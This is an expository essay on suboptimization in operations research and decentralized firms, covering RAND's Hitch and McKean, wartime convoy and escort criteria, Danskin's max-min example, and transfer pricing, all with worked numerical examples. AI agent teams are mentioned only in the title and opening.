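# Suboptimization in operations research and decentralized organizations, and its lessons for teams of AI agents

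## What suboptimization means

Suboptimization is decision-making by the parts of an organization, where each part picks the best option by its own test. A purchasing office that buys the cheapest bolts is suboptimizing, and so is a division that pursues its own profit. Most people now use the word only for the bad result, in which every part does well by its own test but the organization as a whole does worse. Economists at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that advised the US Air Force, made the idea central to operations research in the early 1950s. Operations research is the use of scientific method to choose among ways of reaching an end. The same problem has since come up in accounting, budgeting and supply chains, and lately in teams of AI agents that divide a task.

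### A firm with two departments

A hypothetical firm has a production department and a sales department. Each is a unit, a part of the organization that makes its own choices, and each ranks its options by its own profit. Production can save 100 in set-up costs by switching to long runs of one product at a time, but finished goods then pile up, and sales, which pays for the warehouse, spends an extra 150 on storage. Sales can gain 80 by promising customers rush orders, but these cost production 120 in overtime and disrupted schedules.

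| | Sales refuses rush orders | Sales promises rush orders |
|---|---|---|
| Production keeps to short runs | production 0, sales 0, total 0 | production −120, sales 80, total −40 |
| Production goes to long runs | production 100, sales −150, total −50 | production −20, sales −70, total −90 |

Long runs improve production's result by 100 whatever sales does. The result rises from 0 to 100 if sales refuses rush orders, and from −120 to −20 if sales promises them. Promising rush orders improves sales' result by 80, whichever kind of run production chooses. So production chooses long runs and sales promises rush orders. Each manager has correctly chosen what is best for their own department, but production ends at −20 and sales at −70, when both could have had 0 with short runs and no rush orders.

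The figures are hypothetical, but the conflict is common. IPM's *Balancing Service Levels Production Costs Working Capital* (2025), a consultancy paper, lists standing tensions in manufacturing, including long runs against last-minute changes and finished stock against tied-up capital. The table also has the structure of the prisoners' dilemma, in which each of two suspects gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both would get lighter sentences if both kept silent. F. Heylighen's *The problem of suboptimization*, an encyclopedia page on Principia Cybernetica Web, introduces the subject with that game.

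Now suppose that sales has no rush orders to offer, so only production has a choice to make. If it chooses long runs, it gains 100, sales loses 150, and the firm's total falls by 50. This is still suboptimization in the bad sense, which requires only a lower total, not a worse outcome for every unit. But the remedy is different. When both departments have hurt each other, both would sign an agreement to stop. When only production has acted, it won't sign unless somebody pays it at least 100. Sales loses more than that from the long runs, so there is room for a bargain, but somebody has to arrange it, or headquarters has to end the long runs at production's expense.

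### Hitch and McKean

RAND's economists were using the word "suboptimizing" by January 1951. Watts (2017), in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, describes an internal paper from that month, *What Is the Best System?*, by Armen Alchian and five colleagues. They argued that choosing the best bombing system would require a function measuring its worth to society, which nobody had or knew how to derive. In this early use, the word described a sensible second-best: analysts should use "suboptimizing procedures which give incomplete answers" that still agree, as far as they go, with the missing function.

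Two years later, Charles Hitch, who headed RAND's economics division, published the article that established the term, *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems* (Hitch, 1953). It concerned the criterion, the test by which an analyst or a unit ranks its options. Hitch complained that analysts usually took the first plausible criterion that came to mind, or tried several and split the difference. He wrote that computing an exact answer with the wrong criterion amounts to answering the wrong question. He looked to economics for help. *Combat Problems, Weapon Systems, and the Theory of Allocation* quotes him calling economic theory the only discipline he knew that had tried to explore how lower-level and higher-level suboptimization are related.

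His colleague Roland McKean developed the idea at greater length in a lecture on 22 April 1953. McKean (1953), in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, first distinguished suboptimization from a broader problem he called incomplete optimization, which even a firm with one decision-maker and no departments would face. Full optimization would mean weighing every possible use of one's resources at once, allowing for every outside event, and maximizing what one ultimately cares about. No study does any of this. McKean's running example is a machinery firm that wants a better way to deliver parts to its customers. Its researchers compare rail with a fleet of trucks but overlook air freight. Then management moves the plant, or business booms on the West Coast, and the ranking reverses. Because nobody can trace each delivery system's full effect on profit, the researchers settle for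 the cheapest way to deliver within 48 hours.

McKean treated suboptimization as a special kind of incomplete optimization, distinguished by who chooses. He defined it as choice from a relatively narrow list "by an administrative level other than the highest". A foreman who schedules machines is suboptimizing, and so is a cabinet department that divides its budget among projects. The definition does not imply that they choose badly.

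McKean added in passing that individuals suboptimize too. Someone divides a monthly income among food, clothing and housing, and then delegates to himself, "in another capacity", the choice of particular shoes and cuts of meat, without reconsidering the rent each time he buys meat. The same person, with the same interests and money, makes both decisions, so suboptimization requires only that nobody can consider everything each time. It does not require rivalry or selfishness, although people often assume it does.

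McKean thought that a lower level mostly overlooks what happens in other departments. For example, trucks already in the yard look free to the delivery department. If the firm could otherwise only sell them, their cost is their resale value, but if another department could put them to good use, their cost is whatever that department goes without. McKean expected this error to be minor in private firms, where each department can measure costs against market prices, and more serious in government, especially in costing military operations.

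One department's decision can also raise another's costs. If the delivery department sends some parts by its own trucks, the remaining goods may no longer fill a rail car, and another department pays the higher freight. A department can overlook benefits to others in the same way. The sides of the trucks can carry advertising, but the gain appears in a different department's results. McKean, following Hitch, compared this with a factory that burns soft coal and counts the price of the coal but not the laundry and doctors' bills that the smoke causes its neighbours.

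Targets are also hard to choose, because a single number rarely captures what the higher level wants. "Deliver within 48 hours" leaves out whether deliveries are reliable and whether the parts arrive in good condition. An oil company testing ways to store petroleum has to decide whether it cares about gum content after two months or six, and whether sediment, colour and ash matter too. McKean advised lower-level analysts to use the criterion that top executives would use if they had to study the problem themselves.

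McKean also saw that an organization could change the incentives its units face. The US Navy had started to sell printing and sea transport to military units instead of providing them free, an early case of what later writers call transfer prices. McKean expected such charges to work only where they brought the buyer's criterion closer to the organization's. For example, soldiers look after clothing they buy out of an allowance, but if they had to buy hand grenades out of the same allowance, they might economize on grenades more than the Defense Department wants.

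### From a neutral term to a reproach

Hitch and McKean warned of dangers in suboptimization, but neither treated it as a mistake in itself. RAND's catalogue entry for Hitch's paper, *Suboptimization in Operations Problems*, describes an analysis of its "possibilities, limitations, and dangers". By 1960 the word had come to mean something to avoid. According to the summary in systems-analysis.ru's *Operations Research*, the 1957 textbook by Churchman, Ackoff and Arnoff called a solution "optimal" if it was best for the whole organization and "suboptimal" if it was best only for some of its parts. In *Some Reflections on Operations Research in 1960*, de Cani (1960) credited operations research with introducing the concept and called suboptimization the analyst's "bugaboo". He wrote that the pre-war consultant studied an inventory problem without looking beyond the warehouse, while the modern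 analyst worries about how a better inventory system will affect purchasing and sales.

The neutral sense survived for a time among mathematicians. Danskin's *On Suboptimization* (1966) uses the word for a method of allocating in stages, which works for certain problems of allocation among groups of systems. A later note in the journal *Operations Research*, also titled *On Suboptimization*, proves that this "Principle of Suboptimization" fails for one class of problems involving an opponent, where a planner who must commit first does worse than one who can wait and reply. Heylighen's 1993 page uses the same phrase to mean that optimizing the parts does not in general optimize the whole, so the phrase is ambiguous without a date.

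Most current usage follows Heylighen's. The economist Watkins, in *Suboptimization*, calls it a "common policy mistake" and gives the example of a school that locks up its equipment to prevent theft, so that no student can use it, just as if it had all been stolen. Merriam-Webster defines *suboptimization* as "inadequate or flawed optimization", especially of a part instead of the whole. Gass and Harris (2001), in an encyclopedia entry titled *Suboptimization*, give a technical sense unrelated to organizations, which is solving a problem by a procedure that does not guarantee the best answer.

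The prefix probably contributed to the change. In RAND's term, "sub-" meant "at a lower level", as in "subcommittee". But English already had "suboptimal", which Merriam-Webster dates to 1901, and there "sub-" means "less than". Someone who knew "suboptimal" would naturally hear "suboptimization" as an insult.

### The formal problem

Both senses fit into one statement. An organization has n units, and unit i chooses xᵢ from its own list of options. The system objective, F(x₁, …, xₙ), measures how well the organization does given these choices. The choices may also use a scarce resource, in which case their total use, c₁(x₁) + … + cₙ(xₙ), cannot exceed a limit b. Headquarters wants the combination of choices that maximizes F within the limit. Unit i instead picks the xᵢ that maximizes its own criterion, fᵢ(xᵢ).

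The simple procedure gives headquarters what it wants if F is the sum of the units' criteria, F = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), and the units share no limit. If xᵢ* is unit i's favourite option, then fᵢ(xᵢ) is never larger than fᵢ(xᵢ*). Adding these n inequalities shows that F at any combination of choices is never larger than F at the combination of favourites. Headquarters could therefore let each unit choose for itself without lowering F.

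Real organizations break the conditions, and they can do so in four ways.

Suppose the organization's objective, F, is the sum of its units' separate contributions, but one unit uses the wrong criterion and maximizes something other than its own contribution. This does no harm if the same option still ranks first, as it does when the criterion doubles every figure or adds the same amount to each. If a different option ranks first, F falls short by the difference between the two options' contributions. McKean's examples of wrong criteria are a sales department that maximizes sales per dollar of selling expense, a foreman who minimizes rejects, and a government office that counts letters per typist.

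Ratios are especially misleading because they ignore scale. Watts quotes a case that McKean published in 1964, in which one bombing system destroys 10 targets for $1 billion and another destroys 200 targets for $50 billion. The first destroys more targets per billion dollars, 10 against 4, yet it might, in McKean's words, "invite and lose a war inexpensively". The same problem can arise without an organization. McKean's lecture includes a joke about a motorcycle policeman who judges his progress by how fast he is closing on the car ahead. When the driver suddenly accelerates away, the policeman concludes that his motorcycle has stopped and gets off.

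**Spillovers.** A spillover is a cost or benefit that one unit's choice imposes on another unit. Hitch and McKean used the word in their 1960 book on defense economics, and Watts reports that they listed neglecting spillovers as a common error. A unit's books may be accurate about the unit itself even when it neglects spillovers. In the firm above, let L be 1 if production goes to long runs and 0 if it does not, and define R the same way for rush orders. Production's profit is 100L − 120R, and sales' profit is 80R − 150L. Each department controls one variable, but its choice also changes the other department's profit. In lecture slides on splitting large problems into smaller ones, Boyd uses the term "complicating variable" for a quantity that appears in two units' functions and so links their problems.

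Adding the two profits gives −50L − 40R, so the firm should have neither long runs nor rush orders. Each choice changes the total by a fixed amount, whatever the other choice is, so the firm can fix the problem with charges. If it charges production 150 for long runs and sales 120 for rush orders, each department will reject its option even if it considers only its own profit.

Heylighen explains suboptimization more narrowly than this. He derives it from the principle that a whole is more than the sum of its parts, and gives the example of wolves, which can bring down a moose together but not alone. This explanation fits the wolves, but the firm's total is simply the sum of two separate effects, and the departments' choices still go wrong. Spillovers are enough to cause suboptimization, even without any special gain from working together.

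**A shared scarce resource.** Suppose two workshops share a press that runs 10 hours a day. Workshop A earns 8 from its first hour on the press, 7 from the second, and so on, down to 1 from the eighth. Workshop B earns 15 from its first hour, 13 from the second, and so on, down to 1 from the eighth. Each wants 8 hours. If A goes first, it uses 8 hours and earns 36, leaving B 2 hours, in which it earns 28, for a total of 64. If B goes first, the total is 79. The best division gives A 4 hours and B 6, for a total of 86.

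Both workshops use reasonable criteria, and F is exactly the sum of what they earn. The failure arises only because press time is limited. B cannot use an hour that A takes, and A's accounts do not show what B would have earned in it. At the best division, the last hour earns 5 in each workshop, so moving an hour from one to the other would gain nothing. Economists usually use this test for dividing a scarce resource. Marshall (1953), in *A Mathematical Note on Sub-Optimization*, printed directly after Hitch's article, proved for a simple case the theorem behind what the RAND economists called the "Golden Rule" of such allocation. An eleventh hour would add 4 to the total. Economists call this amount the shadow price of press time.

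**Ignorance of what other units are doing.** Suppose now that headquarters pays both managers by the profit of the whole firm, so that each wants what headquarters wants. Production can build a new line for 30, and sales can advertise the new product for 20. If both act, the firm earns 100 before costs, a net gain of 50. If only one acts, the firm earns nothing and loses what that unit spent. If the managers cannot talk, the production manager should build only if the chance that sales will advertise seems higher than 30 percent, because the expected earnings, 100 times that chance, must exceed the 30 spent on the line. A production manager who thinks the chance is one in four will not build. That is the right decision given what the manager knows, but the firm misses the 50 it would have gained if both had acted.

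McKean's advice to borrow the top executives' criterion does not help these two managers, who already have it. The difference from the first example is the form of F. In that example, long runs had the same effect whatever sales did, so the only information production needed was a correct charge. Here the value of x₁ depends on x₂, so production needs a message about what sales has decided, which no fixed charge can convey.

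### Why organizations delegate anyway

Separate choices can fail in many ways, but having headquarters make every decision is impractical because there are too many combinations to compare. If ten departments have ten options each, headquarters faces ten billion combinations, while the departments, each considering only its own options, examine a hundred in total. McKean made the practical point that top management cannot make all the decisions, so authority passes down the line to the foremen. Four years later, McKean (1957), in *Criteria of efficiency in government expenditures*, explained that breaking problems into administratively manageable pieces is inevitable and brings the danger of inconsistent criteria.

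RAND had learned this from its own work. Around 1950 it began a study of the whole air defense system. The first design called for 54 component analyses, which the team cut to seven. After the study ended in 1951, according to Watts, RAND's managers decided to concentrate on key component problems and not to attempt such a broad study again. RAND could not optimize the whole system even with many mathematicians working on one problem for one client. A company's head office would find it harder, because it has less time and more problems.

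Units also have private information, meaning facts that headquarters does not know. A foreman knows which machine is about to fail, and a salesman knows which customer will wait. Headquarters could ask, but the answers take time, and a unit whose budget depends on its answer has a reason to distort it. A central plan that ignores such facts can do worse than the units' uncoordinated choices, even if its criterion is perfect. Delegated choice should therefore be compared with what headquarters could actually achieve, and neither should be judged against the ideal maximum of F.

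McKean conceded that nobody can show that incomplete optimization leads, in general, toward the thing one wants to maximize, and he thought that some studies might do worse than a coin toss. Hitch was more hopeful. In *Professor Koopman on Fallacies* (1956), he wrote that an analyst has to cut a problem down to workable size, and can still reach useful conclusions if the lower-level criterion is consistent with higher-level objectives. Checking for consistency seems to require solving the higher-level problem first, but Hitch replied that an analyst can recognize the general features of that problem without solving it. For example, someone designing a screen of warships against submarines can know before doing any calculation that the screen is there to get merchant ships across the ocean.

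## Anti-submarine screens and the choice of a criterion

During the Second World War, Britain depended on supplies that merchant ships carried across the Atlantic, and German submarines, called U-boats, tried to cut that route. Enemy action sank 1,562 Allied merchant ships in 1942, the worst year, according to figures that Watts reproduces. The Allies' main defense was the convoy, a group of merchant ships sailing together behind a screen of escorts, warships that tried to find submarines and drive them off before they could fire. Escorts were scarce, so officers and analysts had to decide how large each convoy should be and how many escorts it should get. They were suboptimizing in McKean's neutral sense, because they did not decide what the war required of the shipping, and they needed a criterion for choosing among the options.

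### Convoy size and losses

*Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II* (Sternhell and Thorndike, 1946) collects what the US Navy's operations researchers had learned. Its chapter *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping* starts with how often submarines find their targets. A hundred ships sailing alone give a submarine a hundred chances of a sighting, while the same ships in two convoys of 50 give it two. A submarine can detect a convoy from farther away than a single ship, but the range grows only roughly as the cube root of the number of ships. It can therefore detect a convoy of 64 from about four times as far away as one ship, but the convoy replaces 64 separate targets, so contacts fall to about a sixteenth.

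The researchers then looked at 114 convoys that crossed part of the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943.

| Merchant ships in convoy | Average escorts | Average ships sunk per convoy |
|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| 30–49 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| 50–69 | 6.8 | 1.0 |

Each convoy lost about one ship, whatever its size. The largest convoys had about three times as many ships as the smallest, so a ship in one of the largest ran about a third of the risk. One reason is that a torpedo with a range of 5,000 yards can pass through only three or four columns of ships. The researchers conceded that losses were too few for the statistics to be conclusive, but other data on attacks by groups of U-boats showed the same pattern.

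The same records could have supported the opposite advice under a different criterion. Morse and Kimball (1951), in *Methods of Operations Research*, a textbook based largely on the Navy group's work, pointed out that an attack sank about as many ships from a large convoy as from a small one. Someone who judged by ships lost per attack might therefore "thoughtlessly conclude" that large convoys would not help. Morse and Kimball used the percentage of all ships crossing the ocean that were lost, and by that measure large convoys were clearly better. When the researchers presented their figures, the authorities increased the average size of convoys. Hitch later wrote that, in his experience, results depend far more on the choice of criterion than on the choice of mathematical model.

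### A criterion that keeps ships in harbour

In May 1956 Koopman, a mathematician at Columbia University, addressed the Operations Research Society of America. The address, published as *Fallacies in Operations Research* (Koopman 1956), used anti-submarine formations as one example. Koopman distinguished their offensive use from their defensive use, and for defense he suggested judging a screen by the probability that it keeps submarines from penetrating it. Hitch, who commented on the address, agreed with most of it but thought this criterion looked like a casual choice.

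Hitch tested the criterion by working out what decisions it would lead to. The surest way to have no submarines penetrate the screen is to keep all the ships in harbour. If the analyst adds a condition that ships must sail, the criterion leads to extremely dense screens. But a navy has only so many escorts, so dense screens mean few screens. The purpose of the escorts was to get shipping across the Atlantic, and Hitch asked whether enough could cross with so few screens.

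A hypothetical navy with 48 escorts illustrates the size of the problem. It forms convoys of 40 merchant ships, and four U-boats attack each convoy. From attacks in 1941 and 1942, US Navy researchers estimated that each U-boat would sink about 1.2 ships from an unescorted convoy, and that each escort would reduce this number by about 0.075.

| Escorts per convoy | Convoys | Ships sailing | Ships sunk | Ships arriving |
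|---|---|---|---|---|
| None sail | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 3 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| 8 | 6 | 240 | 14 | 226 |
| 4 | 12 | 480 | 43 | 437 |

The researchers doubted that even 16 escorts would give complete protection, so the second zero is probably too low, but the pattern does not depend on it. A navy that minimized sinkings would stay in harbour or sail only three convoys. Morse and Kimball's criterion, the percentage of ships lost, also favours the densest screens, since it falls from 9 with four escorts per convoy to 6 with eight and zero with sixteen. It worked for comparing convoy sizes because the same ships were going to cross in either case. Here the options differ in how many ships cross, which the percentage does not measure.

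Hitch drew two rules from the example. The first is that the criterion for a low-level problem must be consistent with higher-level criteria, which here means it must favour getting shipping across. The second is to beware of "criteria which have to be repeatedly hedged by constraints" to keep them from giving absurd results.

The second rule needs some care, because every real problem has constraints. The navy really does have only 48 escorts, and leaving that out would make the analysis worse. "Some ships must sail" is different, because its only purpose is to repair the criterion. Such a repair deals only with an absurdity that somebody has noticed, and the next one may be harder to see. The repair can also decide the answer. If the navy in the table minimizes sinkings, it will choose eight escorts per convoy when it requires at least 200 ships to arrive, and four when it requires 400.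 The real decision is then whether to require 200 or 400, and counting sinkings doesn't help the navy make it.

### Offense and defense together

Escorts also sink submarines, so a formation has both offensive and defensive value, and Hitch could hardly think of a practical problem in which only one of them mattered. He rejected the obvious procedure of finding the best formation for offense, then the best for defense, and somehow combining the two. He compared it to the statistical mistake of computing the expected value of a function of two variables by putting each variable's expected value into the function. The separate averages leave out how the variables are related. Suppose two quantities are each 0 or 2 with equal probability, so each averages 1 and the product of the averages is 1. If the quantities always match, their product is 0 half the time and 4 half the time, with an average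 of 2. If they never match, the product is always 0.

Optimizing offense and defense separately has the same defect. Suppose one formation scores 10 for offense and 1 for defense, another scores 1 and 10, and a third scores 8 and 8. Optimizing for offense selects the first formation, and optimizing for defense selects the second. The navy probably wants the third, but neither search finds it, and combining the first two may not produce anything like it. Half the escorts might chase submarines while the other half leave gaps in the screen.

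Hitch offered two better procedures. One is to convert both kinds of value to a common measure. He thought money was irrelevant in Koopman's examples, but merchant ships might work as the measure, since a U-boat sunk today cannot attack convoys next month. If each surviving U-boat would sink two more ships, an analyst can count a U-boat destroyed as two ships saved. The other is to look for a formation that is nearly the best on both counts, which may mean inventing one that was not on the original list. Koopman wanted the analyst to list the "efficient" options, those that no other option beats on one count without doing worse on the other, and let the customer pick, but Hitch thought the analyst could sometimes do better.

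Wartime experience supports him. Morse and Kimball found that, over the middle range of their data, doubling the escorts around a convoy roughly halved the merchant ships lost per attack and doubled the U-boats sunk. The number of U-boats sunk per merchant ship lost therefore rose about fourfold, as the square of the number of escorts. Stronger screens improved both offense and defense, and larger convoys made them possible without more escorts overall. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping* compares two ways of using ten merchant ships and one escort that become ready each day. They can leave every three days as a convoy of 30 with three escorts, or every nine days as a convoy of 90 with nine. Both plans use the same ships and escorts, but the estimated loss rate in the larger convoys is about a tenth of that in the smaller ones, partly because patrol aircraft have fewer convoys to cover.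 Because the hypothetical table holds convoys at 40 ships, it greatly overstates the conflict between dense screens and enough shipping.

### How much the analyst has to know

Hitch's claim that an analyst can solve a small problem well without solving the larger one seems easy to accept in the harbour example, because a ship in harbour obviously delivers nothing. Choosing between four escorts and eight is harder. In the table, the thinner screens get 437 ships across and lose 43, while the denser ones get 226 across and lose 14. The better choice depends on what a surviving ship will be worth later, which an analyst can't determine by studying screens.

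The choice of criterion depends partly on shipbuilding capacity. American yards built 3.5 million gross tons of shipping between January and April 1943, while the Allies lost 1.5 million in all theatres, according to Watts. A navy supported by such yards can tolerate losing more ships than one without them, although the yards can't replace the crews.

Whether to convoy also depends on how long the war will last. Convoys are slow, and their ships spend much of their time in port waiting for the others. The Navy's researchers estimated from US coastal traffic in June 1943 that ships in convoy carried 69 percent of the cargo they could have carried sailing alone. They assumed that 20 percent of lone ships would sink in each month at sea, compared with 4 percent of ships in convoy. Lone ships would therefore carry more at first, but after about three months so many would have sunk that the convoyed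 fleet would carry more each month. Convoys would need six or seven months to move more cargo in total, so independent sailing would have been the better policy in a shorter war.

So the right shipping policy depends on how long the war will last, which no study of shipping can reveal. This is less of a problem for Hitch than it seems, because the analyst only needs to know whether the war will last longer than about seven months. The physicist P. M. S. Blackett, quoted by Watts, recalled that by November 1942 the Allies feared U-boats might prevent an invasion of Europe "in 1943 or even 1944". Planners worried about 1944 knew enough to choose convoys. If they had expected the war to last very close to seven months, the choice would have mattered little, because the two policies would have moved nearly the same amount of cargo. The researchers added that failing to convoy in a long war seemed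 to do more damage than convoying in a short one, which was a reason to favor convoys when in doubt.

Hitch's claim is therefore more defensible than it first appears. The analyst can use the small problem to find the point at which the answer changes, then ask the higher level for a rough judgment of which side of that point it expects to be on. This fails if that judgment is badly wrong, or if the analyst does not realize there is a question to ask.

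The second danger is real because a criterion can be consistent with higher aims over one range of options but not another. By the criterion of safety, convoys should be as large as possible, but large convoys crowd the ports. In the researchers' example, a ship spends 10 days at sea and 15 in port when convoys have 30 ships, but 20 in port when they have 90. Each cycle then takes 30 days instead of 25, which cuts the cargo moved by about a sixth (the researchers put it at 20 percent). They compared this to sinking the same share of the fleet at once. An analyst unfamiliar with ports might not think to check for this effect. McKean advised the researcher and the client to keep probing higher-level objectives throughout the work, because the client is unlikely to provide a suitable criterion at the start.

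### When the enemy replies

Even with the right criterion, splitting a problem into parts can go wrong if an opponent is watching. Danskin's *On Suboptimization* sets out when the method works. Suppose two groups of weapon systems share a fixed budget and the total result is the sum of what each group achieves. The best overall plan must then make the best possible use of each group's share, since otherwise a better use would raise the total. The analyst can therefore find the best use of every possible share within each group, and then compare ways of dividing the budget between the groups.

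Danskin proved that the method also works for certain games, in which each side has a plan that is best against the other's. The analyst can then hold the opponent's plan fixed while checking the parts, and the problem is again a simple sum.

A max-min problem is different. The planner chooses first, the opponent sees the choice and makes the most damaging reply, and the planner wants the choice whose worst outcome is least bad. Danskin gave an example with three systems, in which a defender divides a budget of 1 among them and an attacker then divides an attack of 1. The defender's remaining value is

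x₁e^(−y₁) + 0.9x₂e^(−y₂/x₂) + x₃e^(−y₃/x₃),

where x is what the defender puts into a system and y is what the attacker sends against it. Danskin's solution for the whole problem gives the three systems 0.465, 0 and 0.535, with an attack of 0.615, 0 and 0.385. He then took the first two systems alone, with their combined budget of 0.465 and the attack of 0.615. The best defense of that pair turned out to be 0.434 and 0.031, against an attack of 0.575 and 0.040. The partial study puts resources into the second system, while the full solution leaves it empty. Danskin concluded that an analyst who optimized the first two systems and then brought in the third would never reach the right answer.

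The printed numbers do not support this, because two figures in the attacker's reply seem to be swapped. The formula gives 0.385, 0 and 0.615 as the most damaging attack against a defense of 0.465, 0 and 0.535. At those values, a small increase in attack would add the same damage whether it fell on the first system or the third, as it must when the attacker has no reason to shift. At the printed values, it would add almost twice as much damage on the third system as on the first. If the first two systems face an attack of 0.385, their best defense is 0.465 and 0, as in the full solution.

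Danskin's general point is still correct, and a smaller example proves it. A planner has two groups of systems, A and B, and the attacker will look at both and then hit one. Group B is worth 10 if left alone and 6 if hit. The planner can set up group A in two ways.

| Set-up of group A | Total if attacker hits A | Total if attacker hits B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 10 untouched, 4 if hit | 4 + 10 = 14 | 10 + 6 = 16 | 14 |
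| Worth 7 untouched, 5 if hit | 5 + 10 = 15 | 7 + 6 = 13 | 13 |

The planner should choose the first set-up, and the attacker will then hit A. Suppose a separate analyst studies group A and correctly learns that A is under attack in the best overall plan. Under attack, the first set-up is worth 4 and the second is worth 5, so the analyst recommends the second. The attacker sees the change and hits B instead, and the total falls from 14 to 13. The analyst treated the attack on A as fixed, but the attacker chose A in response to the planner's set-up. Although the total is just the sum of the values for A and B, the choice of set-up for A affects B because it changes which group the enemy attacks.

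U-boats did move this way. Morse and Kimball reported that larger convoys with more escorts eventually made attacks in the North Atlantic no longer worthwhile for the Germans, who sent the boats elsewhere. The gain on that route was therefore much greater than the researchers had predicted, but a study of that route alone would miss whatever the boats did in other waters. Convoy size was also not the only cause of the German withdrawal. Watts attributes the Allied victory of 1943 to code-breaking and to more numerous and better-equipped anti-submarine forces.

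In other cases the enemy's response reduced a gain without reversing it. Morse and Kimball described a region where patrol aircraft flew mostly near the shore, although each hour of flying found more submarines farther out. When planners moved some of the flights offshore, the submarines there became more wary, and contacts soon fell to four or five per thousand hours, still about three times the inshore rate. An analyst who assumed that the submarines would not react would have overestimated the gain, but would still have been right that offshore flights found more submarines.

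## Two divisions and the price of an internal good

In the convoy problems, one navy commanded all the ships, so an admiral could order every captain to follow the analysts' plan. A large company usually leaves more decisions to its divisions. Each division has its own manager and accounts, and the company judges the manager largely by the division's profit. When divisions trade with each other, the amount one pays another for a good or service is called the transfer price. The payment only moves money within the company, but a badly chosen price can lower the company's total profit because managers look at their own division's profit when they decide how much to buy, sell or invest.

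### Why divisions charge each other

According to Sweeney and Sweeney's *Transfer Pricing*, firms split into product lines or territories because central management becomes less efficient as they grow. Enzer (1975), in *The Static Theory of Transfer Pricing*, cited a claim that four-fifths of major US corporations were largely or wholly decentralized, and thought that divisions made managers easier to judge. But without internal prices, the division that sells the finished product would record all the revenue, and the one that makes the parts would record only costs. The parts division would then have little reason to supply good parts, as Baldenius (2009) points out in *Internal Pricing*.

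A firm could instead pay every manager a share of its total profit, which would end the conflict over prices. Baldenius replies that internal trade is usually a sideline for a division, and that profit sharing would weaken the manager's incentives in the rest of the division's business.

In a simple example, a firm has two divisions. The supplier makes a component at a cost of 20 a unit. The buyer finishes the component and sells the product to customers. Nobody outside the firm makes or buys the component. To sell q units, the buyer must set a price that leaves 100 − q per unit after finishing costs. Its net revenue, before it pays for components, is (100 − q)q. The firm's profit is (100 − q)q − 20q, which is highest at 40 units, where it equals 1,600.

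Now let the supplier set any price t and the buyer choose the quantity q. The buyer maximizes (100 − q)q − tq, so it orders (100 − t)/2 units. The supplier earns t − 20 on each unit, and its profit is highest when it charges 60.

| Transfer price | Units | Supplier's profit | Buyer's profit | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 30 | 35 | 350 | 1,225 | 1,575 |
| 60 | 20 | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |

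Economists call the result at 60 a double markup. The supplier adds 40 to its cost of 20. The buyer treats the resulting 60 as its own cost and adds another 20, so customers pay 80, although the firm would earn most by charging them 60. *Negotiated versus Cost-Based Transfer Pricing* (Baldenius, Reichelstein and Sahay, 1999) proves that a supplier who sets the price this way always halves the quantity if its unit cost is constant and the buyer's demand is a straight line, as they are here.

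The price of 30 can come from ordinary accounting. Suppose the supplier also pays 350 a year in rent, regardless of output. Spread over 35 units, the rent comes to 10 a unit, so an accountant who wants the price to cover all costs will set it at 30. The buyer then treats rent as part of the cost of each extra component and orders five too few. The firm's profit before rent falls from 1,600 to 1,575. This loss is small compared with the loss from the double markup, which may be one reason firms put up with it.

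### Hirshleifer's rule

The economist Jack Hirshleifer gave the standard solution in *On the Economics of Transfer Pricing* (1956). The transfer price should equal the supplier's marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. In our example, one more unit adds about 100 − 2q to the buyer's net revenue. The firm should expand until this amount falls to 20, the cost of making the unit, while the buyer expands until it falls to the transfer price. If the transfer price is 20, both stop at 40 units. As with the charges for long runs and rush orders in the firm with production and sales departments, the buyer pays what its decision costs the rest of the firm.

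If the component has a competitive outside market, the right transfer price is the market price. Suppose the supplier can make at most 60 units and can sell as many as it likes outside at 30. Each unit that goes to the buyer then costs the firm 30 in lost outside sales. At a transfer price of 30, the buyer takes 35 units, the supplier sells the other 25 outside, and the firm earns 1,825. At 20, the buyer would take 40 and the firm would earn 1,800. The price of 30 is right here because the extra 10 reflects a lost sale, though it would be wrong if the extra 10 covered rent.

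Sweeney and Sweeney list two conditions that Hirshleifer attached to the marginal-cost rule. The divisions' operating costs must not depend on each other, and an outside sale by one must not affect demand for the other's product. A supplier that sells components to the buyer's competitors breaks the second condition. Hirshleifer also limited the analysis to short-term decisions, in which capacity is fixed.

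Another exception arises when the firm also buys from a powerful outside supplier. Arya and Mittendorf (2010) give the example of computer makers, which combine their own hardware with other companies' software. They find that a transfer price above marginal cost can then be better, because it signals that the firm is unwilling to pay much for the outside input.

In the running example, suppose each finished unit also needs a licence from an outside company, which sets the licence fee that earns it the most. With a transfer price of 20, the outside company charges 40, the buyer sells 20 units, and the firm earns 400. If headquarters raises the transfer price to 40, the buyer wants fewer units at any given fee, so the outside company cuts its fee to 30. The buyer then sells only 15 units, but the firm earns 525. This result depends on the outside company believing that the buyer faces the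 higher price. If it suspects that headquarters will quietly tell the buyer to ignore the transfer price, it has no reason to cut the fee.

### Losses on paper and the case for average cost

At a price of 20 the supplier recovers only its variable cost, so with rent of 350 it reports a loss every year. Headquarters might close the division because of this loss, which would save 350 but lose 1,600, since nobody else makes the component. Enzer warned that marginal rules are of little use for such decisions, which require comparing total revenue with total cost. The supplier's manager may also resent a price that gives all the profit to the buyer, particularly if bonuses depend on each division's profit.

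A two-part price deals with the reported loss. The buyer pays 20 per unit plus a fixed fee of 350 a year, and still orders 40 units because the fee doesn't depend on how many it orders. Headquarters could instead set the fee at 800 to split the profit equally. But if it recalculates the fee each year from the previous year's purchases, the buyer will treat the fee as part of the unit price and order less.

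Enzer went further and argued that marginal cost was the wrong price even in theory. Suppose each unit costs the supplier more than the last, with a marginal cost of q/2 and therefore a total cost of q²/4 for q units. The best quantity is still 40, marginal cost there is still 20, and the firm earns 2,000. The supplier now makes a profit of 400 at a price of 20, because its earlier units cost less than that. But a buyer that realizes the price follows the supplier's marginal cost can lower the price by ordering fewer units. If it orders about 33, the price falls to about 17 and its own profit rises from 1,600 to 1,667, while the firm's profit falls to 1,944. Hirshleifer had already said that the firm must forbid this. Enzer replied that forbidding it amounts to telling the buyer what quantity to order, which defeats the purpose of having divisions.

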